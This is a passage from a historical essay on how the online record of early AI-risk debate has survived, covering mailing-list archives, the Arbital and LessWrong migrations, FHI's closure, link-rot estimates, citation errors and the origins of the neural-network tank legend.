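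The Cryptography Mailing List (2003), a text file of one month's emails from a list that Finney and Dai also wrote for, shows how headers help historians date messages. The line separating one message from the previous one gives the time as 9:24 pm on Saturday 1 March, while the message's header gives 2:24 am on Sunday 2 March, in Greenwich time. Both refer to the same moment, and they differ most likely because the server was on the east coast of the United States. Without the time zone, a historian trying to establish which of two people wrote first could be out by five hours and put the message on the wrong day.

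Each email has an identifier, a string of characters that should be unique to it. When someone replies, their software normally records the identifier of the message they are answering. A program can use these records to reconstruct who replied to whom, even if people changed the subject line or quoted nothing.

The Extropians pages on diyhpl.us do not display identifiers. For example, the page for a March 1999 message in which Yudkowsky suggested changes to More's definition of "extropy" has only the sender, subject and date above the text. A reader has to work out the thread from the subject lines and quotations. This is easy enough in the argument about the lost archive, because More quoted Yudkowsky's whole outburst before answering it, but it is much harder when someone writes "I agree" without quoting anything.

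Identifiers also help show when two pages contain the same email. More's answer to Yudkowsky is on diyhpl.us twice under different numbers, so someone counting how often More mentioned the early archive could easily count it twice. The numbers come from the archive software and can change when someone rebuilds the archive, so they are a poor way to cite a message.

Occasionally an email's identifier survives by accident. The text of the conference announcement from April 2003 contains several stray header lines, including what looks like the email's identifier.

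Other headers record who received a message. Hibbard's copy of the 2006 email shows that Yudkowsky sent it to SL4, extropy-chat, the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list and a list about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Hypermail page for his 2004 message shows no recipients. Without that information, a historian who found the 2006 email in one archive might think that only that list's members had seen it.

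The dates on web pages can also be wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, an index of 1,633 messages from around August 2000, has dates running from July 1996 to February 2036. The last message in the 1999 index made by Critmail is dated nearly ten hours after the index itself. The most likely cause is that some senders' computers had the wrong time. Full headers usually make it possible to catch such errors because they include the times at which mail servers received the message, but a web page often has only the sender's date.

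A scrape can also easily miss attachments. The Extropians index can sort messages by attachment, but a scrape will include the attached files only if it follows the links to them. The program that downloaded SL4 fetched only numbered message pages, so it would have skipped any files stored elsewhere on the site.

Converting a scrape back into a mailbox file makes the messages easier to search and import, but it cannot restore headers that the pages never included. Hypermail often puts identifiers in a page's HTML source, so a scrape of the original pages is more useful than a copy of the visible text. A file in mailbox format is not always an original, because some archives use software to reconstruct the headers in the files they offer for download.

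### The smaller lists

Most of the smaller lists seem to survive but are hard to find. In 2011 a LessWrong reader complained that Dai's work was spread across at least five places, including SL4, everything-list and a decision theory list. Dai replied that most of his posts outside LessWrong were searchable in Google Groups, except those on SL4 and Extropians, the two main lists.

Everything-list, where people discussed the theory that all possible universes exist, grew out of the Extropians list. A GitHub mirror built in February 2018 holds messages from 1998 to 2009. One of them, *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks* (Geddes, 2008), is an imaginary dialogue in which a superintelligence tells Yudkowsky that he was wrong about almost everything. It says that any truly general intelligence would be friendly by logical necessity, so the danger he had warned about never existed. Geddes was responding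 to Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, but a historian who read only the blog would not find this reply. The mirror hides email addresses, including the list's own, which protects the writers' privacy but makes it harder to tell apart two people with the same name.

There is less evidence about the AGI list. In 2006 it was on Listbox, a commercial email service. At least one of its messages survives because Hibbard kept a copy, now on a university server, of an email that Yudkowsky had sent to four lists. The email was part of an argument about whether a machine trained to make people smile might fill the world with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky was about to criticise Hibbard's proposal in a paper, and he told Hibbard that a footnote would link to Hibbard's response and probably also to his own, which "might well just be a link to this email message". This copy is little evidence of what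 happened to the rest of the list, but it shows that published work could depend on one email staying online.

The clearest losses are from Yahoo Groups, a free service that hosted many small mailing lists and whose content Yahoo later deleted. One of these lists was exi-liberty, which Russell Whitaker set up in autumn 2001 for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings". Its Yahoo archive is gone, though subscribers may still have the messages in their mailboxes. Whitaker's description of the list survives in the Extropians archive because Greg Burch quoted the earlier emails in full in his reply (Burch 2001, *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*).

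## What happened to the websites and forums that closed or moved?

Unlike subscribers to a mailing list, readers of a website rarely keep copies of what they read. If the site closes, its text usually survives only if the owner moves it or a volunteer copies it in time. The main texts of the best-known sites in the AI risk record are still online, although some have new addresses and others have new wording.

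### Arbital

Arbital was a website intended as a successor to Wikipedia. It hosted explanations of mathematics and of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words there. The project ended in 2017, after its developers failed to find enough people to write for it. One of them expected the site to stay up, because Yudkowsky was still using it and relied on features other sites lacked.

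Arbital stayed up but became so slow that one user, emmab, downloaded the whole site and released the copy in *Arbital Scrape* as plain web pages that anyone could browse. A reader noticed that a dialogue on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction, was missing. It was back by late June 2019, after *Arbital Scrape V2* added missing pages and working formulas. There are also mirrors on obormot.net and on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong.

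By 2025 nobody could register or log in on the original Arbital site, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. That February the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to copy Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. The announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, explains that many features were imported too, including "lenses", which are alternative versions of a page that readers can switch between. Reading guides and lists of prerequisites work on the imported pages, but writers cannot add them to new ones.

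At least one Arbital page, *Orthogonality Thesis*, lost formulas when it moved to LessWrong, though GreaterWrong's copy still displays them properly. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital* recreates Arbital's index of alignment pages on LessWrong, but it leaves out some duplicates and adds articles on decision theory.

Comments survived too, at least for some pages. In the comment *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) questioned the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal. The obormot.net mirror has the comment with its original address, author and date. LessWrong has the same text, but now shows it together with comments from its own old wiki, which had a separate page on the thesis. In one of these, from May 2016, a reader complains that the wiki page is hard to follow and suggests sending people to Arbital's page instead.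 Anyone who does not know about the merger could easily mistake this for criticism of Arbital's text.

Votes are harder to trace. Arbital users could "like" pages and say how probable they thought a claim was. The volunteer copy records who liked each page. Arbital's page about itself had 25 likes, including ones from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. LessWrong also ranks its wiki pages by likes, but much of the total comes from two people who went through the pages, so the ranking is poor evidence of what Arbital's readers valued. The probability votes matter more for understanding the comments. One person who discussed the orthogonality thesis was surprised by how confident the voters were, but GreaterWrong's mirror leaves out the votes, so that remark is difficult to assess there.

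The import covered only Arbital's public pages. The site also had private groups, and anyone who wants those groups' pages would probably have to ask whoever still has the site's database.

It is unclear whether old Arbital links now lead to LessWrong. The team planned to redirect them once Yudkowsky had approved the result, and hoped this would take a few weeks, but the announcement still describes the redirects as a plan. Some imported comments also contain Arbital links. One of these includes a long number identifying a particular lens, or version of a page, so a redirect that recognised only page names would send the reader to the wrong version.

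If an Arbital link fails, the obormot.net mirror is a good place to look because each page has its original address near the top. The mirror's copy of Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) shows that he created the page in March 2015 and last updated it in January 2017. A historian should therefore treat the text as evidence of his views in 2017, unless an earlier version turns up.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

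The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. A landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website. The journalist Tom Ough describes years of conflict between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

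Losing its website mattered more for FHI than it would for most university departments, because the institute put less and less pressure on researchers to publish in traditional academic ways. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI published several of its influential works on AI as reports, such as Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance (2018) and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

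A successor site for the Future of Humanity Institute lists seven books and about sixty papers, including the two reports. It also links to an oral history of the institute, a collection of its technical reports, and Internet Archive captures of the old website. Most of the books and journal articles were never at risk, since their publishers have them. The collection is the obvious place to start looking for the reports. Nobody seems to have published a list of the reports that exist only as captures. The old site's announcements and staff pages are probably available only as captures too.

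An editor of the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page noted that there did not seem to be much left at the institute's old Oxford address. Someone who follows an old link to a report may therefore conclude that the report is gone, even though a copy is easy to find on another domain. The old site resembles the "zombie" repositories that Macgregor and Davidson found at other European institutions. Its address is part of the university's domain, so FHI's former staff cannot add redirects themselves.

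The successor site has also changed since the closure. Its first four paragraphs are probably the original closing statement, because they include the phrase "increasing administrative headwinds", which Ough quotes from that statement. But the page now links to Ough's article about the closure and a chapter of his later book, so someone has added to it since April 2024. A historian who wants to cite the closing statement should use a capture from that month.

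### MIRI's three domains

The Singularity Institute used the domain singinst.org for most of its early life, then singularity.org for about eight months before it moved to intelligence.org under the name MIRI. Because the organisation never closed, it could move its papers to the new domains, and people who linked to them could update their links. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page cites a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky at an intelligence.org address, so someone must have added or corrected the reference in 2013 or later.

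Nobody can correct a printed paper in this way. Its links to singinst.org work only if MIRI keeps that domain and forwards visitors to the right place. MIRI can no longer redirect the newer links to singularity.org because it gave up that domain.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its old domain hosted a copy of *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The EA Forum's page on FHI cites Open Philanthropy's grants database for its figure of more than $20 million in grants to the institute. Readers who follow either link now depend on the funder to maintain its old addresses.

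### LessWrong's moves

LessWrong has been through several moves, beginning with the import of Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias. These posts kept their original dates, so some are dated before LessWrong opened. The site's old wiki had pages summarizing "Less Wrong" articles from 2006, 2007 and 2008, all of which predate the site. A historian should cite Overcoming Bias as the place where these posts first appeared. Hanson's posts stayed on Overcoming Bias, so the two sides of the 2008 debate ended up on different websites.

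In March 2018 LessWrong changed its software. The team had built a new site at a temporary address and asked long-standing members whether to move it to the main domain. According to *LW Migration Announcement*, 102 of the 376 eligible members voted to migrate and 15 voted to keep the old site as an archive. The team promised to redirect old links to the right new pages and said it would watch the site's traffic for failures.

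Most of the content survived. But one member, commenting on *Leaving beta*, the post that announced the vote, noticed that the questions and results of old polls were missing. The member worried that other small things might be missing too, and asked whether the team would keep the original database. The team planned to keep several copies but did not commit to publishing one, because someone would first have to remove the private messages and email addresses.

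The old LessWrong wiki followed in 2020. *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* (Ruby, 2020) lists 573 pages. The team turned 76 into new tags, which are topic labels with their own pages, and brought over 386 as ordinary wiki pages. The other 111 covered subjects that already had a tag, so volunteers had to combine the old and new text by hand. "Paperclip Maximizer" was one of these, so a link to its current page may not show the text that somebody cited in 2015, though the page's history should include it.

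The team aimed to preserve everything of substance, and Ruby notes that it deliberately included pages that might seem strange on the new site. The list still omits a few pages, including the planning page "Singularity paper", which a historian might want. For now, readers can find the missing pages on the old wiki at its new host name, but the team intended to switch it off eventually.

LessWrong later moved to a different hosting company and rewrote much of its code. In *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)*, the team asked readers to report anything that broke. The site kept its domain name, so the change should not have affected citations unless something went wrong.

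### The agent foundations forum

In March 2015, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small forum for technical discussion of the problems in its research agenda. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) quotes a welcome post that describes the main concern as machines that pursue a proxy for the real goal. The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's forum in 2018. According to the EA Forum, the new site's beta version opened on 10 July and the site launched on 29 October, the day MIRI (2018) announced it.

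The old posts and comments moved to the new forum, and a developer set up redirects from agentfoundations.org, but these later stopped working. In *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, Hebbar complained that this had broken links in many posts about decision theory. The developer replied that the redirects had definitely existed and guessed that something had failed in the previous few months.

Another reader worked out what was wrong. The old forum identified each post by a number, while the new site used a different kind of address. A link to item 32 still sent visitors from the old domain to the new one, but the new site no longer redirected them from the numbered address to the post, "Exploiting EDT". The team repaired the redirects, including those for individual comments. The posts had been online all along, but someone who knew only the old address would have thought they were gone.

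LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share posts, which causes a smaller problem. One user found that when a comment links to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's software displays a link to LessWrong instead. The displayed comment can therefore differ from what the commenter typed, even when nobody has edited it.

### The 2008 debate as a book

MIRI's book of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky puts both sides back in one place, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. It also includes a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a 2013 report by Yudkowsky. The book is much easier to read than the original posts, but it is not an exact copy of them. The foreword mentions "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations", which the book does not mark in the text.

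The book also leaves out most of the discussion. Each chapter ends with comments from the debate's authors and links to the original post for everyone else's. Some of the authors' comments begin or end with an ellipsis, so the editors seem to have shortened them.

Other changes date from the debate itself. In his post "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky quoted a sentence in which Hanson seemed to call an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest, and objected that he used the word for a mind's goals and behaviour, not its power. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. The book has the new wording, and the old version appears there only in Yudkowsky's quotation.

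Hanson then expanded his list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions. The item on antitrust is probably one of them, since Yudkowsky had proposed something very similar. But the chapter still carries its original date, 16 November 2008, and appears under Hanson's name alone. Anyone who used it to learn what Hanson thought before he heard from Yudkowsky would credit Hanson with some of Yudkowsky's ideas. Hanson made these edits on the blog, so the live post has them too, and only a copy archived before the edits would show the original list.

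When Hanson quotes Wikipedia on the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, the book's notes link to the 2008 version of the article. Later edits to Wikipedia therefore do not affect the citation, which makes the book more useful in this respect than an ordinary blog post. The links to comments on Overcoming Bias are less secure, because they use the blog's own comment numbers and could fail if the blog changed its software.

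### Why some moves worked better than others

Whether old links keep working seems to depend mostly on who controls the old address. LessWrong could promise in 2018 that its links would keep working because the new site was taking over the same domain. FHI's researchers had a good collection of their work to offer, but the old links pointed to a domain that belonged to the university. Nearly all citations to a site can therefore break even when most of its text survives.

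The format of the content affects how quickly it can be moved. Patrick Stevens, who wrote much of Arbital's mathematics, asked for a copy of the site's data about a year before emmab's first release and learned that it would be too difficult. Another commenter on that release argued that Arbital's special features had probably added no more than 30 percent to the value of its content, but the LessWrong team had to rebuild many of them before it could bring the pages over, more than seven years after the project ended. The old LessWrong wiki, by contrast, used MediaWiki, the same software as Wikipedia. A program did most of that import, although *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* reports that the clean-up still took dozens of hours.

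Redirects also need someone to check them. The agent foundations links broke without the developers noticing, and were restored because a reader complained where the developers would see it. Having readers who report faults is an advantage of moving content to an active site. A static archive is cheaper to run but may have no regular readers.

Before the 2018 vote, LessWrong members disagreed about whether a static archive would be better than migrating the site. One suggested keeping the old site frozen at a separate address and sending old links there, or to the Internet Archive if that was too much work. Someone replied that the Wayback Machine might have missed some pages, or saved them before the last comments arrived. It was especially likely to lack long discussions that readers could see only by clicking "load more comments". Another member voted to migrate because authors could not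 edit their posts in a frozen archive.

Historians have reason to want an archive, because authors who can edit their old work often do. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, the alignment researcher TurnTrout describes importing all 120 of his LessWrong posts to his own site and retouching every one. Having a second copy makes the posts less likely to be lost, but anyone who cites one now needs to specify which version they read.

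These cases probably make moves look more successful than they usually are. LessWrong had paid developers, and Arbital had readers who cared enough to copy it and notice a missing dialogue. When a personal site with few readers disappears, there may be nobody to announce it or complain about the broken links, so the loss is much less likely to be documented.

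## What share of the cited sources can still be reached?

Books and papers keep the addresses of web pages they cite even after those pages disappear, so an audit of the addresses could find losses that nobody has documented. No such audit of AI risk writing seems to have been published, though one could exist in an obscure blog post or spreadsheet. The closest thing is a remark by the programmer of the searchable Extropians site that most of the links in the old messages no longer worked.

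Some authors check their own links. Gwern Branwen explains in *Archiving URLs* that his software saves copies of the pages he links to and regularly looks for dead links. He expects to lose several percent of links each year, but his checks cover only his own site.

Only a rough estimate is possible for the field as a whole. Reference lists show how many of a work's sources are only on the web, and studies of other fields suggest how many of those can probably no longer be reached.

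### How much do influential works depend on the web?

Three influential works have complete reference lists online. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) discusses which goals people should give a superintelligence. The second work is the book of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) is a long survey of proposals for dealing with the risk from artificial general intelligence. The table sorts the sources they cite by where those sources appeared.

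| | Bostrom | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, book or other formal publication | 7 | 75 | 254 |
| Institute or organisation's site | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Personal site | 1 | 14 | 32 |
| Blog or forum | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Mailing list | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **143** | **314** |
| **Only on the web** | **3 (30%)** | **about 53 (37%)** | **about 60 (19%)** |

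A journal article with a web address counts as a journal article, since a reader could find it in a library if the link failed. Some other decisions are less clear. Ben Goertzel's four pieces in *Dynamical Psychology* look like journal articles, but they count as personal pages because their addresses are on his own website. Moving them to the first row would lower the survey's web-only share from 19 to 18 percent.

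The mailing-list row is the most surprising, because none of the three works cites a message from Extropians or SL4, where people first argued about many of these ideas. Its only entry is a Word document from a Yahoo Groups file store, a 2011 dialogue between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. Checking the links in these works would therefore reveal almost nothing about the state of the mailing-list archives.

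Hennessey and Ge found a median life of 9.3 years for links in scientific abstracts, which gives a rough idea of how many web-only references no longer work. At that rate, 41 percent of the survey's 60 web-only references would still work after 12 years, and about 35 would be dead, or 11 percent of its full list. For the debate book, which is a year older, the estimate is 33 dead out of 53, or 23 percent of its full list. If the Wayback Machine has copies of half of the dead pages, as it did in the general studies, about 6 percent of the survey's sources and 12 percent of the book's would be unreachable.

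The estimate for the book is probably too high, because 20 of its web-only references are posts on LessWrong or Overcoming Bias, both still online. The estimate for the survey could be too low, because at least eight of its web-only references have a tilde in the address, and links to such pages failed especially often in the D-Lib study.

Only five of the about 113 web-only references in the two works are at addresses known to have closed. Four cite reports on FHI's old Oxford site, three in the survey and one in the debate book. Copies of those reports are probably in the collection that FHI's successor site links to. The fifth reference, the Yahoo Groups document, is more likely to be lost because Yahoo deleted the groups' content, but confirming that would require trying the address and looking for an archived copy. Another 18 references have LessWrong addresses from before the site changed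 its software in 2018, so they depend on the site's redirects.

Bostrom's paper shows how repairs can hide link rot. An older copy gives web addresses for seven of its ten references. Five of those addresses are different in the copy now on his website, including all three for sources that were only on the web. A link checker run on the current copy would show how well someone has maintained the page, but readers of the 2003 conference volume still have the old addresses.

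### Which version of "Creating Friendly AI" did Bostrom cite?

One of the addresses that changed was for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which both copies of Bostrom's paper date to 2003. The version history at the end of Yudkowsky's text begins in January 2001 and stops at version 1.0, which he released on 15 June 2001. The survey and the debate book both give 2001. Bostrom may have used the year he read Yudkowsky's text, but he included the version number in the title, so it is clear which release he meant.

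Finding that release is harder because the text has had at least four addresses. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft that April at one address on singinst.org, and Bostrom cited the finished version at another. About ten years later, a LessWrong reader found it at a third and reported in the thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* that many of its links were dead, including the one to a printable version. The current copy of Bostrom's paper links to a fourth, a PDF on intelligence.org. The PDF's title page uses the name MIRI, so the file must date from 2013 or later.

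The PDF differs slightly from the text Bostrom read. That text was finished in June 2001, but the PDF's reference list includes a paper Bostrom published in 2002. Whoever prepared the PDF probably replaced a citation of an earlier draft with one of the published paper. They also changed some links in the preface to Wayback Machine captures from 2011.

The section numbers have changed too. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that Yudkowsky had neglected the role of politics in making AI safe, and quoted a passage on regulation from section 4.2.1. In the PDF, section 4.2.1 is "Pain and Pleasure". Regulation is in section 6.2.1 of the PDF and was in 4.4.2.1 of the April 2001 draft. A reader who had only the PDF might think Hibbard had misquoted the text.

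To find what Bostrom cited, a reader needs the version number, the address he gave, and a capture of that address from about 2003. The original was spread over many web pages, so a capture of the contents page alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky may also have made small corrections after June 2001 without recording them in the version history.

There was a similar mix-up with Bostrom's own paper. FHI's website listed it under 2003 but gave its page numbers in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, which came out in 2009, according to another FHI entry for the paper. Anyone who looked for a 2003 edition of the anthology would not find one.

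### How would a proper audit work?

Before testing any links, an auditor would need to set a rule for which works to include. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a list on LessWrong, would be a reasonable starting point because it includes Hibbard and Goertzel as well as Bostrom. The auditor would also have to specify the edition of each work. The journal version of the survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* has 314 references, but LessWrong's discussion page for an earlier release mentions "250+ references". The auditor should take addresses from the earliest edition available, since later ones may contain repaired links.

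The next step is to collect all the web addresses in those works, remove duplicates and draw a random sample. Suppose the auditor tests 200 links and finds that 60 of them, or 30 percent, are dead. The standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032

The margin for a 95 percent interval is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 percentage points, so the true share of dead links is likely between 24 and 36 percent. Halving the margin would require checking four times as many links.

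This calculation treats each link as independent, but links to the same website often fail together. If the sample averages five links per site, and the correlation between outcomes for links on the same site is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The margin grows to 11 points, and the interval becomes 19 to 41 percent. Limiting the number of links sampled from any one site would help, as long as the auditor then weighted the results by how many links each site had in total.

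Small groups of sources need separate, larger samples. If only 20 of the 200 links led to mailing lists and 6 of those were dead, the interval for the share of dead mailing-list links would run from about 10 to 50 percent, too wide to be much use. The debate book and the survey don't need sampling, because one person could check all of their roughly 113 web-only references in a few days.

The auditor should then test each link several times over a few weeks, and a person should also look at the page, because brief outages and redirects caused errors in earlier studies. The auditor should keep a separate record of links that never worked. One address in the survey ends in ".pd", presumably for ".pdf", and a later correction to its reference list prints a Goertzel address with "ww" instead of "www". The debate book cites two posts on Carl Shulman's blog that it marks as private, so most readers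 could never have opened them.

For every link, dead or live, the auditor would look for an archived copy made near the citation date. The auditor could then sort the pages into preserved, endangered, rescued and vanished, and check whether live pages had changed.

Finally, someone has to read the page and decide whether it supports the claim. In the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy quote Yudkowsky's line that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the version published in December 2014, the reference number for this quotation led to "Value is Fragile", a LessWrong post, when it should have led to a book chapter. An automatic check would have passed the link as long as the post was online. The correction, published in May 2015, moved 29 references by Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and Yudkowsky to their proper numbers.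 Ideally two people would judge each page separately, since they may disagree.

### Why do famous texts survive better than replies?

Famous texts tend to have people looking after them. MIRI kept *Creating Friendly AI* online when it changed domains and produced a new edition, even though Yudkowsky considered the text obsolete. Readers notice when a popular page stops working, and authors who cite it may update their links, as happened with Bostrom's paper. Web archives also find many pages by following links, so widely linked pages are more likely to have been saved.

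Replies and criticisms rarely get this treatment. The debate book, for example, leaves out the comments by ordinary readers. In the LessWrong thread about *Creating Friendly AI*, a commenter mentions that someone called Starglider "has a detailed criticism" but does not give its title or date. If the link fails, a reader can still find *Creating Friendly AI* by its title but has only a pseudonym to search for the criticism.

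There are exceptions. Hibbard's critique is still on his university page more than twenty years later, probably because he kept it there himself. Fame can also give an author a reason to remove old work. Another commenter in the same thread complains that Yudkowsky had "condemned, deleted, and/or simply refused to release" many of his writings, and calls this "brand control". This is one reader's accusation, but an author's approval can affect whether a text stays available as much as its popularity does.

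If replies do disappear faster, the surviving record will make early arguments look less disputed than they were. Suppose 100 well-known texts had 300 replies, and 90 percent of the texts survive but only 40 percent of the replies. A historian would find 90 texts and 120 replies, or about 1.3 replies per text instead of 3. The effect would be worse if critics were more likely than supporters to publish on small personal sites. Nobody has measured how large these differences are.

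An audit based on influential works would have the same bias. Sotala and Yampolskiy could cite only what they knew about and could still find when they wrote their survey, so pages that had already disappeared are probably missing from their list. Influential authors also tend to cite other influential authors, whose pages are the most likely to survive.

The mailing-list archives can help reduce this bias because they contain messages from obscure members as well as famous ones, and the archive software saved them before anyone knew which would matter. An auditor could take a random sample of the links in SL4 messages from 2001 to 2005 and compare it with the links in the debate book and the survey. If far more of the SL4 links were dead, even after allowing for their greater age, that would be good evidence that the works people still read give too favourable a picture of what survives.

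## How does a missing source distort later citation?

If a critic's reply has disappeared, the only trace of it may be a sentence in somebody else's article, and a historian has to decide how far to trust that sentence. This is difficult because writers often misstate even sources that anyone can open. An error in a citation therefore doesn't show that the source was missing. Losing a source mainly makes such errors harder to find and correct.

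### Errors when the source is available

The best figures on how often citations are wrong come from medicine. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations (claims with a reference attached) against their sources. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and that 8 percent were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, an article mentioned "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, an article made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentioned the condition.

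*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, put the total at 25.4 percent. The later review's lower figure reflects a different way of counting and does not mean that authors have become more careful. Many of the studies reported only how many references they had checked, although articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If a study finds 25 errors among 100 references, that is 25 percent of the references but only 16 percent of the 156 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their older set of studies by quotation, they got 17.0 percent.

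The quotations date from 1984 to 2022. Most medical journals went online during that time, yet the error rate stayed flat. Easier access does not seem to have made authors check their sources much more often, though the error rate might have risen without it.

In *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016), an article for the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, the anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal describes how people avoid checking sources. He had read in a 1995 medical paper that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, which made the amount look ten times too high. The paper cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin in the British Medical Journal. A writer who wants to repeat the story can cite the 1995 paper, or cite Hamblin "as cited in" that paper. Many instead cite Hamblin alone without having read him. Rekdal calls this an academic lie, and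 it is very hard to detect because the reference looks the same as one from someone who has read Hamblin.

When Rekdal looked up Hamblin's article, he found no reference, name or date to support the claim about the decimal point, a problem anyone with an internet connection could have discovered. Many books and articles had repeated the claim anyway, some with no reference, as though it were common knowledge.

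*The wrong old narrative* reports a real decimal-point error in a 1939 Science article about dried peas and beans, not spinach. The paper suggests that the researcher Arnold Bender mixed this up with other things he had read and so started the spinach myth in the 1970s. This is a guess about Bender's memory, but nobody could have made it if the 1939 article had been lost.

Copying can also distort the beliefs of a whole field. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped 675 citations between them. Four papers with supportive data received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the original data, while six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim shared the other 6 percent. Nobody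 had refuted those six papers, but most authors ignored them.

Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg found that 95 percent of the citation chains supporting the claim passed through four reviews by one research group, compared with 8 percent for four papers chosen at random. The reviews had no new data on the claim. Some citations also presented guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits came before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations supporting claims about this order of events were to papers that did not discuss it.

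Greenberg could find all this because he could read every paper. If the paper with the word "may" had been a dead web page, readers would have had only the later, more confident version.

*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to figures about irrigation, food and water. It follows each citation chain to its end and counts those that stop at a document that makes the claim without a source or does not make it. A chain in the AI risk literature can also end at a dead link with no archived copy. Nobody can then tell whether the lost page had evidence for the claim, repeated it without evidence, or never made it.

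Writing about AI also contains errors that anyone could have caught by checking the original source. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the presence of snow, to see whether people would notice the flaw. A June 2017 blog post said the network had learned the wrong thing by accident. Gwern Branwen corrects this in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* by quoting the original paper. He also corrects a popular story that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. Their proposal survives, and it was more modest. They planned for ten people to work for two months and hoped for a "significant advance" on one or more problems.

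### The network that learned the weather

Gwern mainly examines a story whose source nobody has been able to produce. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. The researchers then realised that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

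The story helps explain how a machine can do well in training without learning what its makers intended. Yudkowsky told it in 2008 and included it in two book chapters on AI risk. He wrote that he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact". Gwern and several others searched for one for more than five years without success.

He then collected every version he could find, and they differ on almost every detail. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. Some versions have the network fail in front of military officers or inside robot tanks. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. In the version Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the clue was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed, not the weather, and the researchers noticed it within hours.

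Writers who give a source for the tank story usually cite something recent, and those citations tend to lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. In a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus, he introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). His book from the same year tells it in almost the same words but leaves out "the legend of", a change Jeff Kaufman noticed. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman describes finding a set of tank images that seemed to be from the original study, then ruling it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

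The tank story most likely began as a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that it came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone had tested this.

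Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were developing a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which stopped the team from publishing the results. In Gwern's reconstruction, people repeated Fredkin's question until it became a statement that the network had failed, then added details to explain how the researchers discovered the failure. The people who could have corrected the story had moved on to other work, and their best evidence was classified.

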